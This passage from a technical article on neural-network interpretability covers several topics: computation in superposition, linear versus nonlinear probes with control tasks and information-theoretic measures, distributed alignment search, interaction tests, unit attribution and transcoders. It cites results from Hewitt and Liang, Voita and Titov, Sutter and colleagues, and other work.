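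At that size, the per-input method also failed to learn the directions, and the linear probe overtook it. The remedy works best when someone already knows the directions, which nobody does for a language model. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the per-input method, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Nonlinear decoding therefore gains very little on the kind of label people usually probe for, but these tasks held back no combinations, so they can't show whether the failure occurs in language models.

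### Computing more features than there are units

So far, the only question was whether a probe could separate features that were already present. An MLP block also computes new features, and it may compute many more than it has units. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. The obvious method uses one unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), for each pair, which requires 499,500 units for 1,000 inputs.

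If only a few inputs are active at a time, the units can share the work. The construction has four steps, shown here with made-up sizes of 1,000 inputs and 10,000 units:

1. Connect each unit to a random 10% of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The unit outputs 0 if at most one of its inputs is active, 1 if two are, 2 if three are, and so on.
2. To read the AND of a and b, find the units connected to both. There are about 100 of them.
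3. Average their outputs.
4. Answer "yes" if the average is above a threshold.

No single unit computes "a and b", since each responds to thousands of pairs. When a and b are both active, however, all 100 units in the average respond. Other pairs activate only some of them. With five active inputs in total, the expected averages are:

| Active inputs from the pair | Expected average |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.09 |
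| one | 0.4 |
| both | 1.3 |

The averages vary by only about 0.06 from one case to another, so a threshold of 0.85 separates "both" from the rest. This readout is a linear probe on the unit outputs, with equal weights on about 100 units and zero on the others. Its errors come from third inputs that share a unit with a or b. When more inputs are active at once, this overlap becomes common and the readout fails.

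Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active inputs, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log m, where m is now the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the guarantee is useless as an estimate for real networks, although the mechanism works at much smaller sizes. If the inputs are in superposition, the units have to read them through probe vectors and pick up interference, and the required width grows roughly as √m.

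Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer with random weights also makes every AND linearly readable, so the construction doesn't need carefully chosen connections. The readout adds the units on which the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others, as in Newgas's trained network. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the readouts looked similar, and learning the weights instead reduced the loss only by a constant factor. A linearly readable AND is therefore weak evidence that training produced it.

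Hänni and colleagues also explain why a later layer may be unable to use a feature that a probe reads with perfect accuracy. If two features can each be separated perfectly by a linear boundary, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to those boundaries, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of the features linearly separable, because a layer can stretch small distances only by a limited factor. They therefore require each reading to be within ε of 0 or 1 on every input. A probe's margin, the gap between its scores for the two classes, is a better indicator than its accuracy of whether a later layer could use the feature.

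### Limits on what a layer can compute

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) found that computing features takes a far larger network than storing them. They consider a single architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, depending on its weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to tell all the lists apart, at least about m′ log m′.

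Just specifying the order of a million ANDs takes about 18 million bits. A single square layer with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 units to hold that many. In general, if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are constant, n units can compute at most about n²/log n such features, while n dimensions can store exponentially many. The limit on computation holds even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half.

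The earlier example, with 499,500 ANDs and 10,000 units, stays well within this limit, but the construction exceeds it when the number of inputs is large enough. It can do so because it computes every pair, so the weights don't have to record which pairs to compute. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that can handle the whole family of tasks. One particular function may need a much smaller network.

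Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about √m′ log m′ units. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, it gives each AND its own random set of units and sends both inputs to that set. A linear readout averages over the set, and a threshold at 1/2 then removes the interference completely, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues instead allow small errors and add correction layers to keep them small. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts the approximate scheme's capacity of about d^1.5 features with the capacity of nearly d² with thresholding. Shi and colleagues argue that exactness alone can't explain the difference, since the two results also concern different tasks.

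In both designs, a linear probe with a threshold can read the computed features, as long as few inputs are active. The basic version by Adler and Shavit allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of units by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For ten active inputs, v·2ᵛ alone is about 10,000. This increase is specific to their method, and another method may need fewer units.

### What trained networks do

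None of these proofs shows that training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review the evidence, which comes from very small networks and includes a dispute about one of them. Braun and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units to output ReLU(z) for each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the units were jointly computing the outputs. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

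*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), a follow-up, kept the clean targets and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The loss matters because one error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 combined, but a hundred times as much as they do to the fourth-power loss. The best alternative that didn't share neurons between features had a loss about 26 times as high as the network's.

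According to Shi and colleagues, each feature in this network used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit served ten to twelve features. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's units made the second feature the strongest output in every pair tested. This is good causal evidence that the network used the shared code to produce its outputs. Because the readout was linear, a linear probe on the units could also recover the features, though the outputs rose only about 0.81 times as fast as they should have.

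Adler, Alistarh and Shavit used the signs of the weights to find the dedicated sets of units in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs. Language models train on a different loss and on much less tidy features, so these results make shared computation plausible in language models but don't show how common it is.

### At what sparsity a probe should work

The formula for typical interference gives a rough answer. The table assumes a 4,096-dimensional stream, random directions, features of equal strength and a threshold of 0.5. The last column applies when the network computes the AND of every pair of features and writes each result along its own direction.

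| Active directions | Typical interference | False alarms | Active inputs that make about this many ANDs true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 15 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 20 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 8% | 32 |

A linear probe should therefore detect simple features reliably with up to about 100 active at once. ANDs reach this limit with far fewer active inputs, because the number of true ANDs grows with the square of the number of active inputs. Hänni and colleagues find the same growth in their targeted construction, where the interference after the AND layer is proportional to the number of active inputs instead of its square root. If a network computes all pairs, about 15 active inputs produce roughly 100 true ANDs, which interfere as much as 100 active simple features. A network that writes only the ANDs it needs can handle many more active inputs.

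Probes for rare features need lower false-alarm rates. If a feature occurs in one input in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% means that more than nine in ten alarms are false. At a rate of 0.07%, about two in five are false. A trained probe can do better than the table by avoiding the directions of common features, but it may lose some of that gain on combinations of features that were missing from its training data.

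It isn't clear which row describes a language model. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of a real network's features are sparse.

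## Whether a nonlinear probe reads a feature or computes it

When a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may encode the feature nonlinearly, or the probe may have computed the feature from simpler ones that the network had not yet combined.

### XOR before any unit has computed it

In the XOR example, no unit has yet combined a and b at the block input. A linear probe fails there, but a nonlinear probe with two ReLU units of its own classifies every case correctly. The gap between the two probes is as large as it was for "country" in BlueDot's puzzle network, even though the network here has not computed the feature.

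The same small probe can learn any of the 16 yes/no functions of a and b. Five readable yes/no features have 32 combinations, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such functions, and a large enough probe with enough data can learn any of them. The network can't have computed them all, so the probe's success shows only that the features it combines are present.

To check whether a nonlinear probe computes a feature itself, a researcher can fit it twice, once on the full activations and once on only the yes/no answers of linear probes for the feature's ingredients, a and b. For XOR, both versions do equally well. For "country", the yes/no answers to the puzzle's other questions seem to help little, while the full activations give 96% accuracy. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops a similar measure of what a representation adds beyond a baseline. Here the baseline must use yes/no answers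 rather than raw scores, because the size of the food probe's raw score reveals whether the text mentions a country. The check covers only the ingredients the researcher thought to include.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can also succeed by memorizing, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, for each word's part of speech. As a control, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

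| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its lead on the real tags is very weak evidence of nonlinear encoding. Dropout doesn't help, although researchers often use it to keep probes simple. It reduces overfitting to the training sentences, but most words in the test sentences also occur in training, so memorizing their tags still improves test accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units works much better.

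Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

This control would not detect a probe that computes XOR, because a control rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. Two hidden units are far too few to memorize a vocabulary, so the probe would look very selective. A suitable control would give a random label to each combination of a and b. The two-unit probe would learn every such labeling perfectly, so its selectivity would be zero.

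*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control matched to a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To test for this, one control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that they detect more than position.

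However, a network's representations can also contribute to high accuracy on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the test's assumption that representations cannot help with random labels. Representations that clearly identify each word make its random tag easier to learn.

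### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads a feature and one that computes it. They think a probe's purpose is to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. A probe's average prediction error, in bits, equals the uncertainty about the label that remains given the activations, plus a penalty for the probe's imperfections. Every probe therefore underestimates the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest error underestimates it least. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

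For XOR, this correctly measures how much information is present. If the four cases are equally common, a and b together contain exactly one bit of information about XOR. The nonlinear probe recovers that bit, so the linear probe's estimate of zero is wrong. But the bit was already in the original text, so recovering it doesn't show that the network computed XOR.

Pimentel and colleagues point out that as long as different sentences produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentences do. Mutual information therefore can't show what a network has achieved. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

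"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared BERT, an early transformer, with representations of each word on its own. BERT contained more information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It contained more about grammatical relations between words in every language, but at most 12% more. Part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, so it is a poor test of what a network computes from context. This also limits how far the ELMo results apply to other features.

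### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one definition of ease of extraction. They first fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

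For the XOR example, the values are:

| Place | Allowed predictors | Usable information about XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Block input, with a and b | linear | 0 bits |
| Block input, with a and b | two ReLU units and a linear readout | 1 bit |
| Outputs of the two ReLU units | linear | 1 bit |

The block therefore creates one bit of usable information for a linear probe, although no computation can create ordinary information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. Someone with unlimited computing power could already have worked out the message, but decryption makes it usable to everyone else.

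This definition makes the dispute more precise but does not settle it, because it leaves the choice of V open. If the question is what a linear monitor can detect, V should contain linear probes. If the question is what the next MLP block could do with the activations, V should contain networks about as powerful as that block, and XOR then counts as available even though no unit has computed it.

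A richer set of predictors also needs more data. The error bounds that Xu and colleagues prove shrink with the square root of the number of examples and grow with the complexity of the predictor set V. A nonlinear probe trained on a small sample can therefore do worse than a linear one, even if the best possible nonlinear probe would do better.

### Counting the cost of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores a probe partly on the effort it needs. In the paper's setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice only has to correct its predictions. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

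One method includes this cost without sending any weights:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without using a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses it to encode the next block of labels, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
4. They repeat this with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels.

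A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. In a second method, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, using less precision for weights whose exact values matter less.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. The table gives results for the real tags, then for the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Code length with explicit weights | Code length without |
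|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 kilobits | 173 / 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 kilobits | 96 / 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 kilobits | 115 / 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags had the shorter code. At layer 1, the accuracies were within six points of each other, but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long. Code length therefore exposes memorization much better than accuracy does, and Voita and Titov did not have to tune the probe's size to see the difference.

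Description length is much less useful for detecting a probe that computes XOR. A linear probe on a and b has three parameters, and a probe with two hidden units has nine. By a common rule of thumb, each parameter adds half of log₂ n bits to the description for n examples. With 10,000 examples, the six extra parameters add about 40 bits, while sending the labels without a probe takes 10,000 bits. The description is short whether or not the network has computed XOR, because XOR is a simple function of two clean inputs.

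### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses symmetry to decide which nonlinear probes to allow. Suppose two models with linear output layers give the same output scores for every input. Under mild conditions, their final-layer activations can differ only by an affine change of coordinates, meaning an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. A family of probes should not find a feature in one model and miss it in the other just because the coordinates differ.

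Many natural families of probes fail this requirement. For example, suppose a probe may square individual coordinates but not multiply different ones. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the square of the first becomes (x₁ + x₂)²/2, which includes the product x₁x₂ that the probe isn't allowed to compute.

The paper also requires probes to be simple, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. It proves that the only nontrivial families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1, and quadratic probes are the family of degree 2.

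A full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients, so the experiments used a smaller one that adds a single product of two weighted sums of the activations to a linear term. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, this probe's AUC was 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than that of linear probes across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

The symmetry argument is a good reason to try quadratic probes before more flexible ones, but it is weaker than the theorem suggests. The class of probes with a hidden layer of ReLU units is also unchanged by affine changes of coordinates, because the first layer can absorb them. The theorem excludes these probes only through its definition of simplicity. In addition, the proof of the symmetry concerns the final layer. Inside an MLP block, each coordinate corresponds to a particular unit, so a change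 of coordinates is harder to justify there.

A quadratic probe can still compute the feature itself. For two yes/no values a and b, coded as 1 and 0, XOR equals (a − b)², which is a product of two weighted sums. Agreement is the opposite of XOR, so the probe can compute it if both values are readable. The probe's advantage on the agreement task is therefore weak evidence that Pythia had already computed agreement.

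### Comparisons on language models

In practice, nonlinear probes often do worse than linear ones. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age, using short texts with markers such as "man" or "woman". The marker appeared in 10%, 30% or all of the texts, which gave 72 settings with 300 examples each. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network and with a kernel support vector machine, which classifies a text by its similarity to training examples.

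| | Linear probe | Small neural network | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in AUC from the linear probe | – | −0.015 | −0.068 |
| Settings with a gain above 0.005 | – | 4 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Settings where the probe beat chance significantly | 69 | 53 | 46 |

Hai and Li attribute the losses to variance, since a flexible probe fits more of the noise in a small sample. The largest gain was 0.035, for religion in BERT.

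This is good evidence that a nonlinear probe is at a disadvantage when data are scarce, but very weak evidence that nonlinear encodings are rare. When every text contained a marker, linear probes in the main experiment had an AUC of 1.000 for every model and topic, so a nonlinear probe could not do better. In the other settings, the texts without a marker had random labels that no probe could predict. With markers in 30% of texts, Hai and Li calculate a maximum AUC of about 0.755, and the linear probes reached 0.67 to 0.73. A test of nonlinear encoding would need features on which linear probes do badly for a reason other than random labels.

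In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied closer cases using function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. Nadaf then tried to decode the right answer from the activations without adding the vector, and counted a case as decoded if the answer appeared often enough in a decoder's top ten guesses.

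- The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations, decoded 61 of the 72 cases.
- A tuned lens, which first rescales and shifts each activation, decoded one more.
- A small neural network decoded another five.
- No decoder succeeded in the remaining five.

The five cases that only the neural network decoded do not establish nonlinear encoding, because Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe. The logit lens reads only the directions that the model uses to produce words. The tuned lens was diagonal, so it could adjust each activation but not combine them into a new direction. A linear probe can learn any direction and might have decoded some or all of these cases.

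The most striking case is naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Both lenses scored 0.081, while the neural network scored 0.912. A control network trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.346, so guessing common letters doesn't explain most of the success. For the colors of objects, the neural network scored 0.82 to 0.88 in all six models, but the controls scored 0.88 to 0.99. Without the controls, Nadaf would have counted six false positives, because there are so few common colors that ten guesses usually include the right one.

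### Swapping part of the activations

Interventions may help answer this question because they depend on the network's response. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations at one place from the first run into the second, and checks how the second run's output changes. In Nadaf's study, patching restored performance completely at particular layers on tasks that the function vectors steered well, and nowhere on the hardest tasks. Patching helps locate the information, but it doesn't show how the network encodes any one feature, because copying a whole vector transfers everything in it.

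Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, swaps only part of the vector. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might use, with an intermediate value such as "the first two objects are equal". The search then works as follows:

1. Rotate the activations into new coordinates and reserve some of them for the intermediate value.
2. Replace those coordinates in the base run with the ones from the source run.
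3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm would give if its intermediate value came from the source input.
5. Adjust the rotation to improve the match, and test it on held-out pairs of inputs.

For example, the task may be to decide whether "the first two objects are equal" and "the last two objects are equal" are both true or both false. Suppose only the first statement is true for the base input, so the answer is "no". If the first statement is false for the source input, swapping in that value should change the answer to "yes". The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

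Swapping coordinates between two runs in a rotated basis can distinguish a computed XOR from its inputs, a and b. Suppose the network later outputs both a and XOR, and we want to change XOR without changing a. The base input has a = 1 and b = 1, and the source input has a = 0 and b = 1. XOR should change from 0 to 1 while a stays at 1, so b has to become 0. But at the block input the two runs differ only along the direction for a, so a swap that leaves a alone changes nothing. Once a block has written XOR along its own direction, and later layers read it from there, swapping the coordinate along that direction changes XOR and leaves a alone.

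### When the alignment does the work

A nonlinear map can make the same swap before the network computes XOR. It recodes the pair (a, b) as (a, a XOR b), replaces the second number and then reverses the recoding. In the example, (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), replacing the 0 with 1 gives (1, 1), and reversing the recoding gives a = 1 and b = 0. The network then computes an XOR of 1, the value that was swapped in. XOR therefore appears to be in the activations, although the recoding computed it.

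Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. They allow any invertible map in place of the rotation and make five main assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- different inputs have different activations at every layer;
- every layer has activations that can produce each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers;
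- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The map can in effect identify the inputs from their activations and replace those activations with ones that produce the required output. A perfect score therefore provides no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

Their experiments show that nonlinear maps can also use this freedom in practice. On the equality task, a linear map did well in the early layers of a small trained network and much worse in the third. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

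They also tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps also aligned the proposed algorithm with the 31-million and 70-million models, which had not learned it. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights at every size. In the 410-million model, a deep nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score rose at roughly the same pace as the model's ability at the task.

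The result is a strong reason not to treat a successful intervention as proof when the map is very flexible, but a weaker one when the map is nonlinear but simple. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and when Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names absent from its training data, the alignment failed. For one algorithm on the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because the nonlinear map was too small.

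Linear maps aren't completely reliable either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and see no principled way to choose how complex a nonlinear map should be.

### Results that would show a nonlinear encoding

A nonlinear probe that beats a linear one fits both explanations, so the useful tests are those on which the explanations disagree.

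| Test | Only the ingredients are present | The feature is nonlinearly encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with plenty of data | fails | fails |
| Small nonlinear probe on the activations | succeeds | succeeds |
| The same probe on only the yes/no answers of linear probes | succeeds | fails |
| Intervention that changes the feature | has to change an ingredient | can leave the readable features unchanged |

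The linear probe's held-out AUC should stay near 0.5 with more examples and different amounts of regularization, since a probe can also fail because it is undertrained. The nonlinear probe should be as simple as possible, and should do much worse on an untrained network and on random labels designed for the most likely shortcut.

The intervention should follow the shape that the probe found, such as distance from a center, and should work on inputs that weren't used to find that shape. It should also fail on a network with random weights. Checking whether the intervention changes other features is just as important. In the XOR example, the nonlinear map left a unchanged but had to change b, which a researcher would notice only by checking b.

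The country feature in BlueDot's network fits the right-hand column well, since solvers could change it while leaving almost all the other answers unchanged. The color of a disc in Othello-GPT belongs in the left-hand column, since it follows from whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and which player that is. The third test would have shown this only if it had included those two labels.

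Neither of the language-model comparisons includes enough of these tests to establish a nonlinear encoding. The first-letter task in Gemma is a good candidate because the neural network did much better than its control. The next steps would be to train a linear probe on the same activations and, if it fails, to change the encoded letter and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

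## Methods that examine the nonlinear units themselves

A probe shows only what a classifier can extract from activations. To find out whether a network has combined two features, a researcher can change the features and measure how the units respond.

### The interaction test

Let f be any number that depends on two yes/no features, a and b, such as the output of one unit. With the rest of the input fixed, measure f in all four cases and calculate

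f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

This is the effect of adding b when a is present, minus its effect when a is absent. If f is a sum of separate contributions from a and b, the two effects are equal and the difference is 0.

| f | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
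| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat this quantity as a discrete second derivative. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which averages it over many contexts, interprets a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. This interpretation fits AND and OR but not XOR, whose interaction is negative even though neither feature makes the other redundant. "Not both" and OR both have an interaction of −1, so it is worth reporting all four measurements and not just the interaction calculated from them.

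In the two-unit network for XOR, the first unit, h₁ = ReLU(a + b), has an interaction of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The second, h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), has an interaction of 1. The block's output is h₁ − 2h₂, so its interaction is 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, all of which comes from the second unit. In any MLP block, the interaction along an output direction is the sum of the units' interactions, each multiplied by that unit's weight on the direction. These weighted interactions can cancel, so the block's interaction can be 0 even when individual units' interactions are not.

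One way to set a and b in a language model is to write four texts that differ only in the two features. If the weighted sums before the nonlinear function already show an interaction, an earlier layer has combined the features. The other way is to add the directions for a and b to the block input. The weighted sums then cannot show an interaction, apart from the effect of rescaling the stream, so any interaction arises in this block. But the added directions may produce activations that the network never encounters in normal use. The results can also depend on how "absent" is defined. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace a missing feature with a zero vector, an unknown word or the feature's average value.

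The result can also depend on the other features. For example, ReLU(a + b − c − 1) computes a AND b when c is absent, but outputs 0 for all four combinations of a and b when c is present. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore average over contexts. They put the features in a random order, run the test using only the features that come before both a and b as context, and repeat this for other orders. Here c comes before both in a third of the orders, so the average interaction is 2/3. An exact calculation requires exponentially many contexts, so in practice they sample orders or include only features that already seem important.

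The measured interaction also depends on the scale of f. Suppose a and b each add 2 to a score that starts at −4, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The inputs have no interaction in the score, but they have an interaction of 0.28 in the probability. Testing a unit's output or a token's score is therefore safer than testing the final probability.

The interaction test needs no trained map, so it avoids the risk in distributed alignment search that the map does the computation itself. Its main weakness is that it covers only features someone has named. It also doesn't show whether later layers use the combination.

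### Probes just before and just after the units

The simplest method that uses probes fits one linear probe to the block input and another to the unit outputs. For XOR, the AUC rises from 0.5 at the input to 1 at the outputs, which shows that XOR became linearly readable between those two points.

This comparison misses AND because a linear probe can already detect it from a and b with the score a + b − 1.5, so the AUC is 1 both before and after the unit that computes AND. The comparison can also give a false positive, because a wide layer of random units makes many combinations readable. The right baseline is therefore the same block with shuffled weights. The interaction test handles AND correctly, but random units can interact too, so it needs the same baseline if the question is what the network learned.

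### Attribution on raw units

Testing every pair of features at every unit is impractical, so researchers first need to know which units matter for a behavior. Many had stopped looking at individual units because a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had put units at a disadvantage by measuring the block output, where the projection has already mixed the units.

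Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which can continue with "does" but not "do". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verbs. They then gave each unit an attribution score, kept the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their average activations, and checked how much of the difference remained. Circuits made of unit outputs were about 100 times smaller than those made of the coordinates of the block output.

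The attribution score estimates how much of the result comes from a unit by multiplying the change in the unit's activation between two inputs by the slope of the result with respect to that activation. The method, RelP, calculates the slope on a linearized copy of the model that holds the attention pattern, the rescaling factors and the sigmoid in Swish fixed. With this method, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 units were enough to reproduce the difference almost perfectly. A sparse autoencoder needed about the same number of features. Arora and colleagues checked this on the original model, so errors in the linearized copy could not inflate the finding.

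They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used attribution to identify 257 units, selected 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit switched the answer from the capital to the state.

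This is good evidence that the selected units affect the answer, but weaker evidence that their labels are correct, because the researchers chose the units by their descriptions and chose a different multiplier for each group. More than 200 of the high-scoring units remain unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

A more basic problem for studying nonlinear computation is that attribution can't distinguish a sum from a product. When two numbers are multiplied, RelP halves the slope so that the contributions add up to the product. If a and b are both 2, then a + b and a × b are both 4, and RelP credits 2 to each input in both cases. The interaction test, with 0 as "absent", gives 0 for the sum and 4 for the product. Attribution also misses any computation that decides where the model attends, because it holds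 attention patterns fixed. It is still useful for finding units to test for interactions.

### Transcoders and the units they imitate

If a feature is spread over many units, a list of important units may be hard to interpret. A transcoder replaces the MLP block with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. It approximates the block as

MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each fᵢ is the activation of one feature and dᵢ is the direction that feature writes to the output. Each activation is a weighted sum of x that counts only if it passes a threshold or is among the largest. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates what the block does to the activations. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature write to the outputs of later blocks.

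On a given input, the active features act linearly. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one and connect the features into an attribution graph that ends at the model's next token.

However, a transcoder can imitate a block without using the same mechanism. The XOR network computes ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). A transcoder could instead learn ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which has one unit for "a without b" and another for "b without a". The two agree whenever a and b are each 0 or 1, but if both are 0.5, the original outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

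In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how closely transcoder features correspond to the original units. They counted a feature as matching a unit if its input weights and output direction both had high cosine similarity with the unit's, usually above 0.6 or 0.7. The models have gated units. When strongly active, a gated unit outputs roughly the product of two weighted sums, g and u. Since g × u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4, the unit responds positively along one direction and negatively along another, so they treated each unit as two features.

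| Model, two-thirds of the way through | Transcoder features that match one unit | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The matching features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active much more often than the rest. They accounted for 47% to 58% of activations in four Qwen 3 models, and for less in early layers, where the share could be close to zero. Some of the matching features are important to the computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the features that matched a known set of addition units reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

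The other features were much less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, about 22,000 recurred in the second run, and 10,500 of those matched a single unit. Most features that did not match a single unit did not recur. The roughly 11,500 that did may represent real combinations of several units.

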